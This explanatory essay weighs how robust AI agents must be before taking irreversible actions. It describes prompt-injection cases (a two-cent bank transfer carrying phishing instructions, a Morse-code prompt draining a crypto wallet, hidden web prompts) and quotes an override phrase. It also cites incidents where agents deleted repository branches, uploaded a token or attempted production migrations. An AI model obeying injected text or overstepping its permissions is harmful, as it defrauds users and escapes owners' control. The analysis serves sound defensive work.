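# How much adversarial robustness a model needs before it can be trusted with irreversible actions

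## Agents, irreversible actions and the attacks that can trigger them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it misbehave. In a chatbot, a robustness failure produces bad text. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a command line, a browser or a payment service, so the same failure can send money to a stranger or delete a database. Developers can make such failures rarer, but they do not guarantee that none will happen. Anyone who lets an agent take irreversible actions therefore has to decide how often an attacker may succeed, and what could compensate for a model that fails more often than that.

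### From a request to an action

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Given photos of receipts from a business trip, for example, it transcribes each one, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding a cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

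The model only produces text. Before each step, the software around it assembles a context, a single text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and whatever the agent has read so far. The model then produces either words for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email or the account and amount of a transfer. The tool call has no effect until ordinary software reads it and carries it out. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model takes its next step. A developer can place a check, called a gate, between a tool call and its execution, and much of the disagreement about irreversible actions concerns what that gate should be.

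Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), the tools, and the environment, which determines what files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Even a well-trained model can be exploited through an overly permissive tool. The model's robustness is therefore different from the safety of the whole system, though people often quote a figure for one as if it described the other.

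### An attack that cost two cents

An agent's weak point is its context, where the user's instructions and data from strangers both arrive as text and the model can't reliably tell them apart. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes what this meant for bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme work at Blue41, a security company that tested the bank's assistant, which answers customers' questions about their accounts in the app.

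In the demonstration, the attacker sent a bank customer €0.02 and wrote instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description field, which the sender fills in. The attacker didn't need to do anything else. When the customer later opened the app and asked a routine question such as "Show me my recent transactions", the assistant fetched the transaction records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the model as context. The model treated the description as an instruction, and the assistant showed the customer a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again.

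That message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real transactions, which made it far more believable than a phishing email. bunq's guardrails missed the attack because the description, read in isolation, looked much like ordinary transaction data and contained none of the stock phrases (such as "ignore previous instructions") that filters catch easily. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents and has a commercial reason to emphasize the limits of filters, but the mechanism is clear enough to judge without relying on the company's word. bunq has since added mitigations, and Blue41 confirmed with the bank that they work.

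In this kind of attack, called an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types prompts designed to get a model past its own safeguards. Asking the user to confirm an irreversible action, such as a payment, is a sensible defence against an injection, because the user is the victim and would refuse if the action were clearly described, but it is useless against a jailbreak, because the user would say yes.

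The bunq assistant did not move any money, and the customer would still have had to fall for the message. But Vissers and Van hamme point out that the risk grows with what the assistant can do, and attackers elsewhere have already manipulated agents that can make payments. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, records that an attacker sent a prompt in Morse code over the social network X and got two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. Two months later, another entry in the monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), listed two active campaigns, documented by the security firm Zscaler, in which instructions hidden in websites caused agents to make unauthorized payments. CBS News' *AI agents are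 roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have begun to detect customers' personal agents at work inside their accounts.

### What makes an action irreversible

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on whether anyone can undo the action, who can, how soon they must start, and how much money or effort it would take.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever wants to undo the action must already have the authority to write the state back without another person's intervention. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log can satisfy the first condition but not the other two.

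Most actions fail at least one of these, and for those actions the cost of recovery matters. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines optimistic and pessimistic measures of this cost for actions with uncertain outcomes. The optimistic measure is the lowest cost of successfully undoing whatever the action brought about, and the pessimistic measure is the worst-case cost. An action with a small worst-case cost is much less consequential, because the agent can recover from any of its outcomes within that cost. The pessimistic measure seems the right one to use when an attacker may be choosing the outcome.

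The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) sets out the rules banks follow for ordinary euro transfers. If the payer's bank recalls a transfer before settlement, the transfer is cancelled. After settlement, the bank can send only one recall, within 10 banking business days for a duplicate or a technical error, or within 13 months for a fraudulent instruction. The recipient's bank then has 15 banking business days to answer. It will reject the recall if the recipient refuses or doesn't respond, has closed the account, or has too little money left in it. If it accepts, it may charge a fee.

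These rules don't fit an injected payment well, because the recipient whose consent may be needed may well be the thief. If the customer's own agent sent the instruction through the customer's own access, the customer's bank also has to judge whether the instruction was fraudulent as the rulebook defines it. If the bank decides it wasn't, the customer can only use a weaker procedure, a "request for recall", which depends on the recipient's consent and which the bank must describe as carrying no guarantee. The rules therefore make a euro transfer partly reversible, but only for a limited time and with someone else's cooperation. Cryptocurrency transfers are even harder to reverse. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives crypto transfer tools as an example of how an agent can do immediate and irreversible financial damage.

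A deletion can be much easier to reverse if a backup exists and the user can reach it. Without a copy, deleting unique data is permanent. Even with a backup, restoring a file can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases in which an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited the same file, and someone undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. In all eight cases, this erased the colleague's work. A procedure that merged the versions instead kept the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, and left the file alone when both edits touched the same line. So even with a perfect backup, how soon someone notices a mistake affects how hard it is to repair.

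Researchers disagree about whether sending a message is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable, meaning that it can't be exactly undone but a further action, here a correction, can leave things acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deletion does not make the reader forget. Both seem right about different emails. A correction repairs nearly all the damage from a wrong meeting time but none of the damage from a leaked password or customer list, though changing the password limits the harm. An attacker who steers an agent's email tool is likely to want leaks of this kind, so the stricter classification is the safer default when the danger is injection.

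### Four ways to the same deleted database

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, only one of which is an attacker.

The first cause on the list is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would have approved, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. The second is honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach and treats a shared resource as a disposable test copy. The third is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own.

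In every example Anthropic gives from its internal incident log, the agent was overeager and no attacker was involved. One agent deleted branches in a remote code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations against a production database.

Robustness to attack addresses only the third cause. An agent that resisted every injection could still delete the wrong branches because someone asked it to "clean up". A low attack success rate is therefore at best a necessary condition for trusting an agent with irreversible actions. Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action before it runs. A gate that judges the action itself can work regardless of what caused the action. That is a reason to spend effort on gates, although it doesn't show how well any particular gate performs.

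### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on how the tester defines that goal. In the bunq case, a tester could count a success when the phishing message appears on the screen or only when a customer falls for it. The rate also depends on who is attacking, how many tries they get and which safeguards are switched on, so a percentage reported without these details means very little.

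The number of attempts causes the most confusion, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a tester builds ten scenarios, such as an agent sorting email or an agent paying invoices, and makes ten injection attempts in each. Five of the hundred attempts succeed against agent A, all in the invoice scenario, and five succeed against agent B, each in a different scenario. The attack success rate is 5% for both agents when counted by attempts, but when counted by scenarios with at least one success, it is 10% for agent A and 50% for agent B.

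Suppose the tester had made only the first attempt in each scenario. If each of B's five successes was equally likely to come on any of the ten tries in its scenario, the chance that none came on the first try is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The tester would therefore more likely than not have reported an attack success rate of zero, even though an attacker with ten tries can break the agent in half of the scenarios.

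Repeated attacks can be worse than this. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, ten attempts give the attacker a 40% chance and a hundred give 99.4%. Real attempts are not independent. Some feature of a scenario may defeat a given attack every time, in which case repeating it gains nothing. But an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the model or its defence responds, can do better than the formula suggests. When one wrong payment is enough to do the damage, the chance of at least one success is usually the figure that matters, and the success rate per attempt can greatly understate it.

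### How much irreversible action agents take now

All this would matter little in practice if agents rarely did anything irreversible. The best-known attempt to measure how often they do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies build on its models, and had Claude classify each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

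Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

These figures are less precise than they look. The sample covers one provider. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and in validation Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But some customers may have people reviewing the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The classifier could not separate real use from tests, so some of the financial trades in the data may never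 have taken place. It also looked at each call in isolation, which hides any harm that builds up over a sequence. Sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding sessions with many small file edits, which probably lowers the share of irreversible actions.

Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. More importantly, the figure describes ordinary use, whereas someone who hijacks an agent will go for its most damaging tool, however rarely the owner uses it. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of 536 agent tools gives some idea of what an attacker could reach. It labels 115 of them (21.5%) as irreversible. Those labels are drafts, and when Sufi later reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the catalogue. Most of the others were higher.

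Use of agent tools is also shifting towards action. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and used downloads to estimate how much people use them. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the estimated share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. A tool can be downloaded without an agent ever calling it. Most of the tools that change something do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

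There are four main answers to what an agent needs before it may take irreversible actions. The most direct is to set a maximum attack success rate based on the stakes, so that the expected loss stays within a chosen limit. The second, which many security researchers prefer, is to assume that attacks will succeed and deny any model exposed to them the power to do irreversible harm. The third is to let the agent keep that power but require a person or an automated reviewer to approve each irreversible action. The fourth is to sort actions into permission tiers, each with its own rule, and redesign the tools so that fewer actions are irreversible.

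## The view that the stakes should set a maximum attack success rate

To choose a maximum attack success rate, an owner can start from the losses a successful attack would cause. A rate that would be reckless for an agent that wires money can be acceptable for one that reorders printer paper. On this view, the owner should spend more on robustness when more is at stake, and stop when the next improvement would cost more than the losses it would prevent.

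### Why not demand perfection?

Security engineers have often started from a stricter standard, the traditional threat model, in which a defender has to block every possible attack because a determined attacker will keep trying until one works. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that this can't be right for ordinary internet users. If it were, any imperfect defence would be worthless, and nobody could say which of two weaknesses to fix first. It would also be hard to explain why most people ignore most security precautions and still escape regular harm. Textbooks soften the standard by saying that protection should match the value of what it protects, but Herley finds this principle too vague to act on. Setting a maximum attack success rate based on the stakes is an attempt to make it precise.

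Making an agent more robust can also make it less useful. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards for a finance agent on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases. With no safeguard, 38.3% of the attacks succeeded and the agent approved 41.1% of the legitimate cases. The paper's own safeguard cut attack success to 15.0% and kept approvals at 39.3%. A stricter design, adapted for comparison, cut attack success to 0.9%, but approvals fell to 8.4%.

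Which of the two safeguards is better depends on the stakes. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is an attack and each legitimate case that the agent fails to approve costs the business $1. Over 10,000 cases, the stricter design loses about 3,090 more approvals and prevents 0.14 more successful attacks, so it is worth using only if a successful attack costs more than about $22,000. The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the percentages won't apply to current agents, but the trade-off probably will.

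### Risk budgets and safety cases

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling what an agent can access by estimating the risk of each access, adding up the risks over a task and comparing the total with a threshold. Permission systems for human staff tend to grant broad access on the assumption that most people act in good faith, fear the consequences of abuse and work at a limited pace, none of which holds for an agent. Du and colleagues trace the idea of basing access control on quantified risk to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, and note that few organisations have adopted it.

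The running total matters because a series of permitted actions can add up to an attack. An injected log entry might induce an agent to restart a service repeatedly, and a rule that allows each restart would let the agent keep the service down indefinitely. In Du and colleagues' system, some limits come from the user's request, such as a ceiling of $200 per transfer. Others come from past runs of similar tasks. The monitor steps in when the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or the amount of text processed exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs. On the hardest of their four benchmarks, this cut average attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% with almost no loss in completed tasks.

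These thresholds are mostly counts of activity, but a single call can empty an account. Except where the user sets a spending limit, they are based on what is normal for the task and depend little on the stakes.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a limit based on the stakes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The one in this paper concerns a chatbot whose own users try to jailbreak it for help with large-scale harm. The developer has to show that expected harm stays below a threshold *T*, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. To estimate the harm, the developer multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success would do. If the result exceeds *T*, the developer does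 not release the chatbot. If it rises towards *T* after release, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues measure robustness in hours of work. A red team (people the developer pays to get past the safeguards) records how long it takes to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer compares this with the time real attackers would be willing to spend. A safeguard that everyone can break eventually may still be good enough if most attackers would give up first.

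This may not carry over well to agents. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is difficult to make where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, or where the harm arrives faster than the developer can respond. Both are true of a payment triggered by an injected instruction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly cautions that, for misuse in general, red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk will take more research.

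### Calculating the tolerable rate

For an agent, the estimate needs five numbers. Let *N* be the number of tasks the agent performs in a year, *s* the share of those tasks in which it meets an attack, *a* the attack success rate, *m* the miss rate of the gate between the model and the action, and *D* the loss from each attack that gets through. Then:

expected yearly loss = *N* × *s* × *a* × *m* × *D*

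If the owner accepts an expected loss of at most *B* a year, rearranging gives:

*a* × *m* ≤ *B* / (*N* × *s* × *D*)

The right-hand side is the highest rate at which attacks may get past both the model and its gate. Without a gate, *m* is 1 and the model has to meet the limit alone.

Take an agent that performs 1,000,000 tasks a year and meets an attack in 1 of every 10,000, and an owner with a loss limit of $1,000 a year. The figures are invented. The agent faces 100 attacks a year. If each success costs $2,000, *a* × *m* must stay below 1,000 / (100 × 2,000), which is 0.5%, or one successful attack every two years. If each success costs $1 million, the limit is 1 in 100,000. A good gate relaxes the demand on the model considerably, as these limits on *a* show:

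| Loss per success | No gate | Gate misses 10% | Gate misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| $50,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| $1 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The attack success rate here must be the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once during the task. If the attacker gets ten independent tries in each task, a model with no gate stays within the 0.5% limit only if each try has at most about a 0.05% chance of success.

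An owner can count tasks and roughly estimate the loss, and testers can measure the attack success rate and the miss rate with varying confidence. The share of tasks attacked is harder to estimate, because the owner may never notice failed attacks, or even some successful ones. An error in that share changes the maximum attack success rate by the same factor. If the agent meets an attack in 1 task in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the limit at a loss of $2,000 per successful attack falls from 0.5% to 0.005%.

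### When it pays to ask a person

The same quantities can settle when an agent should stop and ask. Each question costs something in attention and delay, and it prevents a loss only if the agent has met an attack, the attack has fooled the model and the person notices. If *c* is the chance that the person notices and *k* is the cost of asking, then asking pays when:

*s* × *a* × *D* × *c* > *k*

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially the same rule to every kind of agent failure: intervene when the expected harm averted outweighs the downsides of intervening.

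If 1 in 10,000 tasks is attacked and 1% of attacks succeed, one task in a million is hijacked. If asking a person for confirmation costs $0.50 each time, it is worth the money only when more than $500,000 is at stake, even if the person catches every hijack. If the person catches only 13.6% of hijacks, the threshold rises to about $3.7 million.

Those thresholds, which would rule out nearly all questions, assume that the agent asks about every task. Suppose it asks only before paying a new account. If 1 legitimate task in 100 involves such a payment and practically every hijack does, a million tasks will produce about 10,000 of these payments, one of them a hijack. With a perfect checker, asking is then worthwhile when more than $5,000 is at stake. Asking also catches the agent's own mistakes, which the formula leaves out. If the agent gets 1 in 1,000 of these payments wrong on its own, the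 threshold falls to roughly $450. The rule therefore justifies a few well-chosen questions at much lower stakes than asking about every task.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of targeting in runs of 6,000 tasks with 20 actions each. When a gate reviewed the actions that seemed most likely to fail, 14.75% of tasks still contained at least one seriously harmful failure. When the gate also took account of how much damage a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it, the figure fell to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. A cruder rule, which ranked actions by chance of failure times consequence, lowered it to 5.82% but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%.

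However, the simulation involved no people. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures, so the simulation can rank the rules but cannot predict how much harm they would prevent. One result also casts some doubt on the proposal to add up risk over a task. When Zhang and colleagues gave each task a running risk budget, harmful tasks rose to 11.82%, because a used-up budget diverted scrutiny to low-risk actions late in the task. They simulated random failures, whereas Du and colleagues worry about repeated restarts by an attacker, so both groups may be right about their own case.

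### Attackers choose their targets

Attackers look for agents worth attacking, so the share of tasks attacked varies, although it has been treated as fixed so far. A thief who wants money will persist only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, which Herley says includes the work of finding victims and turning access into cash.

The second of these is often harder. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password typically needs a "money mule", someone who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. An agent that can make irreversible payments removes the need for a mule. Irreversibility therefore makes an agent more attractive to attack and the damage from each successful attack harder to repair.

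If the share of tasks attacked rises with the stakes, the tolerable rate falls faster than the formula suggests. In the example above, moving from $2,000 to $1 million per success multiplies the loss by 500. If the share attacked also grew 500-fold, to 5% of tasks, the limit would drop from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Real attacks won't increase in exact proportion to the stakes, but an owner who estimates the share attacked from a low-stakes trial and then gives the agent access to the company's main account is likely to have badly underestimated it.

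High stakes also attract more persistent attackers, which raises the attack success rate. In one part of the tests by Du and colleagues, fixed attacks beat their system 6.4% of the time, while attacks that a search procedure had refined against it succeeded 15.7% of the time. Most of the successful refined attacks tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the system was not designed to withstand. When the researchers restored the genuine descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2%. An attacker with enough at stake would presumably look for such a weakness.

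An agent with little to steal can still be worth attacking if attempts are cheap. An attacker breaks even when *a* × *m* times the gain from a success equals the cost of an attempt. If a success yields $2,000 and an attempt costs $10, including the trouble of moving the money, the attacker breaks even when *a* × *m* is 0.5%, and an agent below that rate isn't worth attacking. If an attempt costs two cents, as the transfer to the bunq customer did, the break-even rate is 1 in 100,000.

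The cost of attempts is probably falling. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make it possible to tailor attacks to everyone, whereas attackers previously had to choose between cheap generic attacks on many people and expensive tailored attacks on a few. In the paper's test on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, a language model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but model prices had already dropped a hundredfold for similar quality. Small targets have long been protected because they weren't worth the trouble of attacking, and that protection may not last.

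Defenders of the stakes view can reply that these objections justify keeping the calculation but making its assumptions more pessimistic. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each attack's chance of success by its severity and rates a model by the highest result, so strength against common attacks can't make up for weakness against a dangerous one. *MATRA* (2026), which models the ways into an agent system, considers both the easiest attack path and the total exposure across all paths. Judging the attack success rate by the strongest attack seems right, since an attacker who finds that attack will use it.

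Using worst-case figures for every input can make the limit impractically strict. If the owner assumes that every task is attacked, the limit at $2,000 per successful attack becomes 1 in 2 million, and hardly any agent could be shown to meet it. Clymer and colleagues also worry that an overly conservative evaluation would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. A reasonable compromise is to assume that attackers use the best known attack and that the share of tasks attacked is well above anything the owner has seen.

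### Losses that arrive together

One attack can reach many agents at once without costing the attacker more. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) estimates that an attacker can write a false news item for less than a cent, and that each trading agent deceived by it places around $16,000 of orders in the direction the attacker wants. A thousand such agents on the same news feed would place $16 million of orders. That figure is the value of the orders, not of any losses, and the attacker would need capital and market access to profit from them.

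The agents can also worsen each other's losses. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a fake headline about a stock, and all three sold their whole position. They then simulated a market containing 400 agents that traded as the models had, and a single headline crashed the market in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a headline. The loss from a successful attack therefore depends on how many other agents the same attack fools.

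The expected-loss formula handles this poorly because it considers only the average loss. Suppose the earlier agent, with 100 attacked tasks a year and $2,000 at risk in each, instead faces campaigns that hit 500 tasks at once, and the attacks in a campaign either all succeed or all fail. A campaign arrives once every five years on average and costs $1 million if it succeeds. The average loss is the same as before, so the formula still allows an attack success rate of 0.5%. But at that rate the owner now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 million, instead of a roughly even chance of losing $2,000. A company with $500,000 in the bank could easily absorb a $2,000 loss, but a $1 million loss would bankrupt it.

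Insurance can spread such a loss only if other policyholders aren't suffering it at the same time. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, points out that pooling the risks of environmental damage does not reduce the cost of bearing them when they are highly correlated across a population. Agents that share a model and a news feed seem likely to have the same problem.

One reply is to add a second limit, on the chance of a severe loss. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs an agent's expected costs and benefits but also caps the probability that the loss exceeds a severe level *H*. Suppose the company in the example wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing over $500,000. With 0.2 campaigns a year, *a* × *m* cannot exceed 0.05%, a tenth of the limit based on the average.

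*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) replaces the average with a measure that gives large losses much more weight. For a loss *L* it is

(1/δ) × ln E[*e*^(δ*L*)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes, and δ reflects how much power the attacker has to make bad outcomes more likely. Take a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million, and let δ be 0.00001 per dollar. The average loss is $10, but the measure comes to about $19,900. If something outside the model stops any loss at $100,000, the average falls to $1 and the measure to $1.72. The choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary, and the first figure depends on it heavily. What survives a change of δ is that a hard cap on the loss does far more good than the average suggests. For some kinds of loss, the measure is infinite unless there is a cap.

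Loss caps are the best answer to the problem of ruin, partly because the owner can set them without knowing anything about attackers. In simulations by Wang and Saxena, hard loss limits and automatic halts outside the model removed the crashes. An attacker can repeat a capped transfer, so the owner also needs to cap the total. Correlated attacks also require a cap across all the agents that share a weakness.

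*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) builds a cap into a form of insurance. Before each action runs, software prices its risk and allows the action only if the price fits within what remains of a reserve. The reserve needed to let an agent use half of its authority differed by a factor of 22 across four test settings, so a limit that suits one business may be useless to another. Chen considers commitments to outsiders the hardest to insure, because no budget can price unilaterally reversing an obligation to a third party. That seems too broad, since a $50 refund to the wrong customer may be impossible to recover but can't cost more than about $50. The claim does fit a leaked customer list or a signed contract, where a dollar cap doesn't help because nobody can say in advance how large the loss might be.

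### A gate can fail on the same attacks

The formula multiplies the attack success rate by the gate's miss rate. Measuring the two separately works only if the gate is as good at stopping the attacks that fool the agent as it is at stopping the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks fool the agent, and the gate, tested on all 1,000, misses 100. Multiplying 5% by 10% gives 0.5%, which just meets the limit at $2,000 per success. But if the same persuasive wording works on both, the gate might miss 25 of the 50 attacks that fooled the agent. Then 2.5% of attacks get through, five times the limit, even though both measured rates were accurate.

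Some overlap should be expected when the gate is itself a language model. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules decide most of an agent's actions. A reviewing model decides only the rest, because it reads untrusted content and could itself be a target for injection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of injection attacks on agents, the system reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. Refusing every action that would have gone to the reviewer made no measurable difference to attack success, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.1% to 42.7%. This suggests that overlap is not inevitable and needs to be measured in each system. Owners can account for it by testing the agent and gate together and using the share of attacks that get past both.

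### Why irreversibility makes waiting valuable

The calculation also leaves out the option of acting later, because it compares only acting with not acting, and more careful inputs won't fix this. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed why this matters, using the decision whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it after learning that it has little value, but development can't be undone if the land turns out to be precious. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it lets the owner use what they learn later. This value exists even for an owner who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

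For example, suppose an agent has found an instruction to pay $2,000 to a new supplier account and can pay today or tomorrow. If the instruction is genuine, paying today is worth $60 to the business, because of an early-payment discount, and paying tomorrow is worth $50. There is a 1% chance that an attacker planted the account details, in which case the business loses the $2,000 if the agent pays. By tomorrow the supplier will have confirmed or denied the details.

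Paying today is worth 0.99 × $60 − 0.01 × $2,000, or $39.40 on average. That is better than never paying, so a business choosing only between those two options would pay. Waiting and then paying only if the supplier confirms the details is worth 0.99 × $50, or $49.50. The delay costs $9.90 on average, but checking saves $20 on average by removing a 1% chance of losing $2,000. If the bank could reverse the payment at no cost, the business would have no reason to wait, because paying today and cancelling if the supplier denied the details would be worth $59.40.

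Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the resulting rule for business investment, which is to commit to something irreversible only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. For an agent, the rule makes delay worthwhile only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If a payment sits in a queue overnight and nobody checks it, the delay loses the discount and brings no information. If the supplier's answer exposed only half of planted details, the information would be worth $10, and paying today and waiting would be almost equally good. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a bid misses its deadline or an attacker gets in before the agent has installed a security fix.

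Hempel and colleagues apply this principle to a coding agent, in a case where the information arrives without anyone asking for it. A guide that the agent reads online includes an instruction to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate guides include the same instruction, so nobody can tell yet whether the hook is an attack. The system applies the change to a temporary copy and lets the agent keep working. When the agent next saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to the attacker. The system blocks the transmission and discards the hook, and the real files never change. Holding actions this way added about two milliseconds to each file operation. It works less well for messages to the outside world. The system can hold a request while the agent keeps working only if the agent doesn't need the reply. Otherwise,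 someone or something has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out.

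## The view that a model open to attack should not have the power to do irreversible harm

A maximum attack success rate is only as reliable as the estimate of how often attacks succeed. Many security researchers prefer not to rely on that estimate when an action can't be undone. They assume that an attacker will eventually take control of any model that reads text from strangers, so they design the surrounding system to keep a hijacked model from doing serious harm. In terms of the earlier formula, they try to bring the gate's miss rate to zero for whole classes of attack, so that the model's own attack success rate no longer matters.

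### One channel for instructions and data

Web developers faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. If a program pastes the text into its own query, the database runs those commands. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

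*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have a remedy equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, or can mark untrusted passages, but these measures only lower the odds of a successful attack. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. The owner should assume that an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

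Attackers can also keep trying. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that companies advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, when 95% is a failing grade in web security. Willison later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will find the 1% that gets through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

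Herley objects that most attackers don't persist against most targets. This is a good objection for an agent that reorders printer paper, but a weak one for an agent that can make large irreversible payments, because such an agent attracts the attackers who do persist.

Models have also become harder to hijack. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that he doubted the system could catch. In that attack, a software package includes instructions to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool steals data. Many legitimate packages include similar instructions, so nothing in the text distinguishes the malicious one.

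### Removing one of three properties

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it out. Willison advises people who assemble their own agents from different tools to avoid the combination entirely.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hijacked agent that can't send anything out may still be able to delete a database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta's "external communication" property to include changing anything, and its "access to private data" property to include access to sensitive systems. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of the three properties within a session.

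In Meta's example, an assistant that manages an inbox receives a spam email containing instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove the first property by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. Removing the second means running the assistant in an environment without private data, which works for a test but not for someone with a real inbox. The developer can remove the third by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

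David C reports a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Few people would let a stranger who emails them delete their files, so a model reading that stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them either.

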